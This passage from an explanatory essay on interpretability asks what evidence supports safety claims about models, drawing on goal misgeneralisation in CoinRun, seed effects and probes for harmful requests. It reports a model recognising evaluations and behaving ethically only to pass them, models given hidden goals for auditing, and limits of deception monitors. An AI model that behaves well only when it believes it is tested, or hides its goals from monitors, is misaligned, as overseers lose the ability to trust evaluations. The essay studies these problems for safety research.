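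None of this requires access to the network's weights. In one respect that is an advantage, because a cause that applies to all three tasks has to be more general than one circuit. Some researchers explain the loss of generalisation by the declining role of induction heads, but the one-layer transformer in the urn experiments also lost its ability to generalise, and it never learned induction heads.

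The account has several weaknesses. It applies only after a short initial period of training, and the researchers tested its forecasts only on sequences from the training tasks. They also had to know the two candidate solutions beforehand. Their measure of complexity does not account for operations that may be easier for a transformer than for a Python program. In three of the classification conditions, the compressed programs for the two predictors were about the same size, and the formula failed to predict the memorising that occurred. The formula fitted well after the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising program by five in these conditions.

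Such a correction can make any behaviour look optimal, which was the danger in answering McClelland by adding resource limits. The formula is more convincing where it had to predict something new. It implies that the time before memorising takes over should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. In the urn experiments it did, although the last two measured times departed from the predicted curve. The researchers also had to reduce the learning rate during training to observe memorising at high diversity within a reasonable time. With a constant learning rate, networks often stopped short of full memorising. In linear regression, a gradual reduction solved this when training began with 500 warm-up steps but not with 5,000, and the formula has no term for the length of the warm-up.

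### One recipe, several algorithms

The formula also has no term for the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, so it makes the same prediction for any two networks with the same training time and task diversity. This works for Wurgaft and colleagues' tasks, but other experiments show that the seed can determine which rule a network learns.

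Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answer for every training string. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "())(", so the training data contained no strings like it. The networks varied in depth, number of attention heads, weight decay and seed.

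All 270 networks classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly. On strings like "())(", most of them consistently followed one of the two rules, nesting or counting. Networks with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on their settings and the seed. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, so the architecture limited the options. Weight decay favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in networks with one or three layers. The preferred rule therefore depended on depth, which is a problem for any account that ranks solutions by a single measure of simplicity, such as Wurgaft and colleagues'.

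A few one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, instead classified the unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone, accepting any string that began with an opening one. They cannot have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it accepts half of the incorrect ones. Other one-layer networks passed through a similar stage before settling on the counting rule. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-bracket rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Someone who knew only the final loss would have no reason to suspect that the networks still had this rule, so in this case the course of training helps explain what the finished network does.

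Seeds can also matter when networks go on to learn a new task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks saw the cities only as strings of characters and had to infer a map. Their final losses were all within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network (trained it further) to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 networks reached 0.30. When they paired the starting weights of one run with the data order of another, neither the weights nor the order predicted the result, so a good outcome depended on the combination.

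An intervention indicates that the lucky networks had acquired useful internal representations. Yang and Park trained two poor networks to match the internal representations of a good one, and their accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 0.27 and 0.28. When they trained the poor networks to match the good one's outputs instead, the networks agreed with it more often but still failed on mixed examples. Networks with almost the same outputs can therefore have different representations, and the difference becomes visible only when they have to learn something new. Yang and Park found a similar effect in two language models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but only when they copied representations from the deeper layers.

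In other ways, networks trained from different seeds can be very alike:

- *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports maps of how attention heads respond to different kinds of token during training. Four seeds produced strikingly similar large-scale patterns, with some differences in detail.
- In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the subjects of the training texts that contributed most and least to learning changed in broadly similar ways across seeds, apart from one run in which learning failed.
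- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports losses for a model with 300 million parameters. They varied by a standard deviation of about 0.008 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, and by almost as much when only one of them did.

Networks can have similar loss and large-scale structure but differ on a particular skill, because loss and large-scale structure are averages over many tokens. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly across seeds on several benchmarks, even when the data order stayed the same, while their loss on Wikipedia text was relatively stable. These models are small, and none of the evidence shows how much seeds matter for the largest models, which developers can rarely afford to train more than once.

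Networks do not always go through the same stages in the same order. In grokking, a network memorises first and generalises later, the reverse of the order in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the late switch to generalising usually comes with a drop in the network's complexity. The loss-complexity formula does not easily explain why memorising should come first. A network that has memorised a fixed set of sums and one that can add both fit the training data almost perfectly. Because the formula favours simpler solutions, it should favour adding from the beginning. Wurgaft and colleagues trained on a constant supply of new sequences, so their formula need not cover this case. Explaining it requires an account of how quickly gradient descent can build each solution, as well as which one is simpler.

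### Explaining a recipe and explaining one network

An account of learning is most useful for predicting the effects of changing the training recipe. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts, for example, that with enough different tasks the memorising and generalising forecasts become nearly identical, Δ*L* approaches zero, and the network continues to generalise however long training lasts. Nobody could derive this prediction from the weights of one finished network. Similarly, researchers traced an effect on the residual stream to Adam by training the same model with a different optimiser.

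But this account depends on a computational-level one. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to examine the structure of the data and assume a nearly optimal learner that prefers simplicity. They could write down both predictors because they had designed the urns. For a language model, someone would have to specify the possible "tasks" in trillions of words of text, then write and compress a program for each way of solving them.

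When several solutions fit the training data, researchers also have to examine the particular network. Yang and Park tried to pick out the 15 best of their 278 networks before fine-tuning. The 10% of networks with the lowest loss included only two of them, about as many as chance would give. The 10% that scored best on a linear probe included seven, though most of the networks in that group were not among the 15 best.

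Li and colleagues had more success with attention patterns. In some networks, one or more heads treated positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones differently from other positions. Networks with such heads on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones, so the researchers could predict how a network would behave on new inputs. But when they removed the heads, they found that some had been pushing the network away from the nesting rule. The heads are therefore a good sign that a network has learned the rule, but not necessarily part of the procedure that applies it. A researcher can use them to predict how the network will classify new strings, but still has to intervene on the network to find its algorithm.

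## Which level a safety claim needs

All 270 of Li and colleagues' bracket networks passed the ordinary test, yet they disagreed about strings like "())(". A developer who calls a language model safe faces the same problem, because people will use the model on inputs that nobody tested. How much the developer has to explain depends on the claim:

- **The model will behave acceptably on new inputs.** This concerns only the input-output map, and a single bad output can refute it.
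- **The model is not concealing what it knows.** This compares an output with a representation. A wrong answer alone does not show whether the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it.
- **The model's goal is the one its developers intended.** This concerns the problem that the behaviour solves, which belongs to the "why" at Marr's computational level. Two different goals can lead to the same outputs on every input tried so far.

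### A coin at the end of the stage

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a stage, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else, so the reward is exactly what the designers wanted. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the network still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the stage.

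Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a network keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than the reward it learned from. It differs from an ordinary failure, such as the CoinRun player dying or getting stuck. It also differs from a badly chosen reward, which lets a network score well by doing something unwanted, whereas the CoinRun player scored badly on the reward that trained it.

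Watching the player during training could not have revealed this. In every training stage, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same path, so an observer who starts with even odds and updates by Bayes' rule will still have even odds after a million stages. A stage with the coin in the middle can distinguish the two goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player seeking the coin would miss it 5% of the time and a player heading for the end would miss it 70% of the time. One miss then makes the odds 14 to 1 in favour of the end, and two misses make them 196 to 1.

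Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition on this kind of inference. They also ask whether any goal explains the path better than a fixed habit, such as a memorised list of moves. In a small grid world, they could calculate both probabilities. The table gives them as negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| What the player does | Explained by a goal | Explained by a habit | Probability that the player has a goal |
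|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after the starting point has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

By this definition, a goal is the best summary of what the player does. The observer does not need to know whether the network represents a goal anywhere. Langosco and colleagues concede that the method is limited because it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals and the calculation soon becomes too large in complex environments.

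Even "go to the end" is ambiguous, since the player might be heading for the wall or simply moving right. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the player walked through it all 114 times that it got there. The network has two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward and is used to train the actor. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to it. Someone who inferred the player's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the player would stop at the wall, so behaviour was the better guide in this case.

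Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training stages made goal misgeneralisation much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the stage was enough for the player to find coins everywhere. Mazes needed more variation. A player that learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

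Training data sometimes doesn't determine which choice is right. One game-playing agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on what goal the designers intended.

A developer can fix the problem easily, but only if they suspect that the coin's position matters. These experiments on small networks that played arcade games show that correct rewards can produce wrong goals, but not how often this happens in language models.

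### How far testing goes

*The limited upside of interpretability* argues for relying on behaviour. An agent and its environment affect each other in complicated ways, and there may be no way to predict the result in fewer steps than the process itself takes. If so, the most efficient way to find out what an agent will do in an environment is to run it there. Langosco and colleagues' results fit this view, since running the player in altered stages showed what it was heading for. Davies and Khakzar think most deep learning research relies on the same assumption. They compare it to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained people by stimulus and response until the 1960s.

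However, tests support claims only about inputs like the ones tested. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.3%, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Over ten million uses, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 30,000 failures. This limit holds only if the tests are a random sample of the model's actual use. The researchers could not have learned how the agent behaves when the coin is in the middle of a stage by testing it on more stages with the coin at the end.

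A model that can recognise tests creates a worse problem. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic encountered it with its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector, a direction in activation space that they add to or subtract from a model's activations while it runs. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, so that it captured the difference between recognising a test and not recognising one. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

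The researchers measured behaviour in both cases, but they needed a fact about the model's representations to judge how informative the first measurement was. They did not need to know how the model used those representations. The 8% is not a rate for ordinary use, because developers write such tests to bring out bad behaviour. Even for the tests themselves, it could be too low, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, or too high, if the subtraction disturbed the model in other ways. Google DeepMind calls the second possibility a core difficulty of such experiments. One way to check for it is to subtract an unrelated vector of the same size, much as Kaya compared rounding errors with shuffled copies of them.

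In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compares tests for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may teach us something, but they are unreliable because a deceitful respondent may lie.

### Reading and steering representations

Anthropic's method belongs to a family that *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes as top-down and bases partly on cognitive neuroscience. Researchers start with a concept that matters for safety, such as honesty or power-seeking, and look for it in the activity of a whole population of neurons, without first dividing the network into small parts. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) separates reading representations from controlling the model. Researchers read a representation by giving the network pairs of contrasting inputs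 and extracting the difference in its activations, and they control the model by modifying those activations.

Dan Hendrycks, who worked on *Representation Engineering*, and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of work on mechanisms have failed to give insight into the behaviour of AI. They blame a flawed assumption at the foundation of the field. Williams and colleagues report that the two call the field reductionist, and reply that it need not favour the smallest parts. The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether studying finer parts helps to support a safety claim.

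In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways of detecting whether a user's request to a chat model had a harmful purpose. Both used the same activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. One was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer. The other was a sparse probe, which uses only a few entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The researchers expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful entries should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

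They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, then checked them on another 1,014 of the same kind and on 3,850 from other sources with other kinds of disguise. Some of the harmless prompts quoted harmful text, for example to ask how many words it contained. A harmful prompt was labeled harmful even if the model complied, so the probe had to detect the user's purpose rather than the model's refusal.

The researchers measured how well each probe ranks prompts using AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher value than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on new prompts of the same kind and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A sparse probe with a single dictionary entry could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 entries, it fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly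 worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations instead of the activations themselves. The table shows how much this lowered the score.

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Similar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
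| With further training on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The approximation therefore lost information that made little difference on familiar prompts but mattered on new ones. A developer who checked the dictionary only on familiar prompts would not have noticed the loss.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders, because they had helped to clean the data. One of the dictionary entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, and a linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcut. The researchers then removed such differences from the data, which helped both probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods can expose this kind of accidental pattern about as well as sparse autoencoders can. Smith and colleagues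 also mention a study by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat sparse probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

These results favour coarse representations for monitoring, at least for one concept in one model of 9 billion parameters. But even a monitor with a high score can raise mostly false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and the probe catches 99% of harmful prompts and flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In 100,000 prompts, it would flag 99 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

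Training data for concealment probes is also harder to label. The researchers could label a prompt as harmful by reading it, but nobody can label what a model knows and withholds unless someone has arranged it in advance. A probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information, as with the belief states that Shai and colleagues decoded, but steering can test this.

Researchers could avoid the need for labels by checking that none of a model's features has to do with deceit, but they would need a nearly complete list of features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the known features in artificial data, while accounting for about 71% of the variance. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On his numbers, the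 list would cover about 3% at best, so not finding a deceit feature in it would be weak evidence that the model has none.

### Beliefs and goals as the unit

The claim that a model is concealing something implies that the model takes one thing to be true and expresses another, which is more than saying that a feature is present. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are beliefs, desires or degrees of confidence about a proposition, such as that it is hot outside. He points out that we explain people mainly by their propositional attitudes, and he expects these to be central for AI too. He proposes the challenge of "thought logging", or building a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time.

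The Sonnet 4.5 case shows why this might be the right unit. A feature for "being tested" could be active when a model believes it is being tested, doubts it, or is reading an article about tests. A log entry such as "90% confident that this conversation is a test" would distinguish these cases. A second entry, "wants to pass the test", would help explain why the model behaved well. Safety claims about concealment and goals concern beliefs and desires like these.

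The main difficulty is that nobody has settled what makes a pattern of activations a belief about one thing rather than another. Williams and colleagues separate the vehicle of a representation (the pattern itself) from its content (what the pattern is about). A direction that responds to cats will usually also respond to cat-shaped objects. Philosophers disagree about whether a representation's content depends on what causes it, on what it leads the system to do, or on something else. Williams and colleagues also ask whether current models have the mental states that lying requires, which can't be settled with a probe that separates true statements from false ones.

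A model may also lack a single attitude to record. GPT-4's probability judgments about related events contradicted each other, so the designer of a log would have to choose which judgment counts as the belief. In CoinRun, the actor and the critic favoured different outcomes. Human terms might not fit the model either. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) discusses a neuron that correlates well with the sentiment of a text. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, because it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. If the same is true of belief, a thought log could be easy to read but misleading.

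Chalmers's approach would address whether the network represents a goal at all, which Langosco and colleagues' definition does not. They note that goal misgeneralisation can happen in a network that does not search for ways to achieve any internal objective. The CoinRun player may have learned only to keep moving right. A complete log of its desires might then be empty, but its developers would still be wrong to say that it was after the coin. Researchers could first check a log of beliefs on networks whose correct beliefs they can calculate, such as the small transformers trained on hidden Markov models. They cannot calculate the correct beliefs for a large language model.

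### Taking the whole network apart

Some researchers still aim to understand networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a researcher who works on this programme, gives two reasons. The first is that competing hypotheses about a model, such as whether or not it is scheming, may fit its outputs equally well, and understanding its mechanism could show which is right. The post compares behavioural tests to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which exposes many false assumptions at once. The second reason is that future models will probably be very different, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

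The post offers some evidence of progress. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour of a language model involved over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. It left the MLPs unexplained. Newer circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity contain only about half a dozen channels and neurons. Researchers tested these by replacing each component outside the circuit with that component's average activation over the whole range of training text. But the newer circuits come from models that the researchers trained from scratch to be easy to interpret, so they are weak evidence about the models people use. The post also reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available.

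Amodei supports this research but sets a lower standard than full understanding. He wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He says each advance makes it possible to diagnose more problems. In 2025 he expected such a scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Such a scan could support the claim that a model probably has no serious fault of a known type, but not the claim that it will never deceive anyone.

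A reader who replied to the post doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because models absorb more detail from the world than any person can hold. The defender might answer that a person only needs to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time, but being certain of even one answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it, which again takes an account of the whole network. Less certain arguments face practical problems such as self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a part that a researcher has removed, so the experiment makes that part look less important than it is.

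Hewitt and colleagues warn that scientists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and the map has not been enough to understand the animal. A complete account of a model's circuits would face two more obstacles, because several accounts may fit equally well and quantisation may change the behaviour of the copy that people run.

The reader's objection is a convincing argument against claiming certainty, but it applies just as much to every other method. Promising that no input will ever produce a certain behaviour requires knowledge of the whole network, and nobody can currently make that promise for a large model on good evidence. Developers therefore have reason to limit their claims, but partial circuits may still help support the more limited ones.

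### Choosing the level by the task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in 2025. Neel Nanda explained why in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team was disappointed by its own progress and that of others. Sparse autoencoders still made large approximation errors, and the behaviour that now matters for safety often involves long chains of reasoning and many tool calls.

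Under the new approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety and a proxy task they can measure on current models to track progress on it. They start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing or steering, and turn to more complicated ones only when these fail. The team cites the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as an example, because a vector from one pair of prompts worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on sparse autoencoders.

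A proxy task can also test understanding. Google DeepMind describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Amodei describes a similar exercise, in which one team deliberately put a flaw in a model and several others had to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. Success in such an exercise is better evidence for a method than a low approximation error, because the organisers know the right answer.

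Hewitt and colleagues likewise think there is no single right level of description. Behavioural tests alone are too coarse to predict future behaviour well, and a full mechanistic account is too detailed to reuse from one case to another. Everyone accepts some abstraction, since nobody would explain a model by the atoms in its chips.

Success on a proxy may not carry over to the real problem. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. It would do perfectly on a benchmark full of admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically. Planted goals have a similar weakness, because a goal that researchers add by fine-tuning may leave different traces from one that arises without being planted. The CoinRun player's tendency to go right, for example, arose because training never penalised it.

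Repeated observation cannot fix every gap in partial understanding, either. The summary of Nanda's July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, would help if other techniques filled the gaps. Taken literally, this means detecting 81% of all uses if every concept is used equally often. For a concept the method can detect, watching for longer soon makes up for misses, since the chance of missing three independent uses is only one in 1,000. But if a model's deceit depends on one of the 10% of concepts that the method never detects, watching for longer will not help.

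One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised a different objection, that researchers who must justify each project by its expected impact will avoid the open-ended work that leads to the biggest discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Google DeepMind does not want the ambitious work to stop, but would judge it by results on tasks, like everything else. This dispute concerns how to divide research effort and does not change what evidence a developer needs for a particular claim.

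Researchers can choose a method to suit the task only when they know what they are looking for. Google DeepMind makes this distinction for sparse autoencoders, which it considers useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model but worse than a purpose-built dataset for studying something already known. For claims about goals, researchers can combine both approaches by examining a network's internals for possible goals, then constructing situations in which those goals would lead to different behaviour.

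Langosco and colleagues' study contains both steps on a small scale. They calculated which parts of the screen most affected the critic's estimate, and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did. This made the wall a plausible goal, although the designers had not intended it. The test with a passable wall then ruled it out as the actor's goal, which left "move right" as the better account of the player's behavior.
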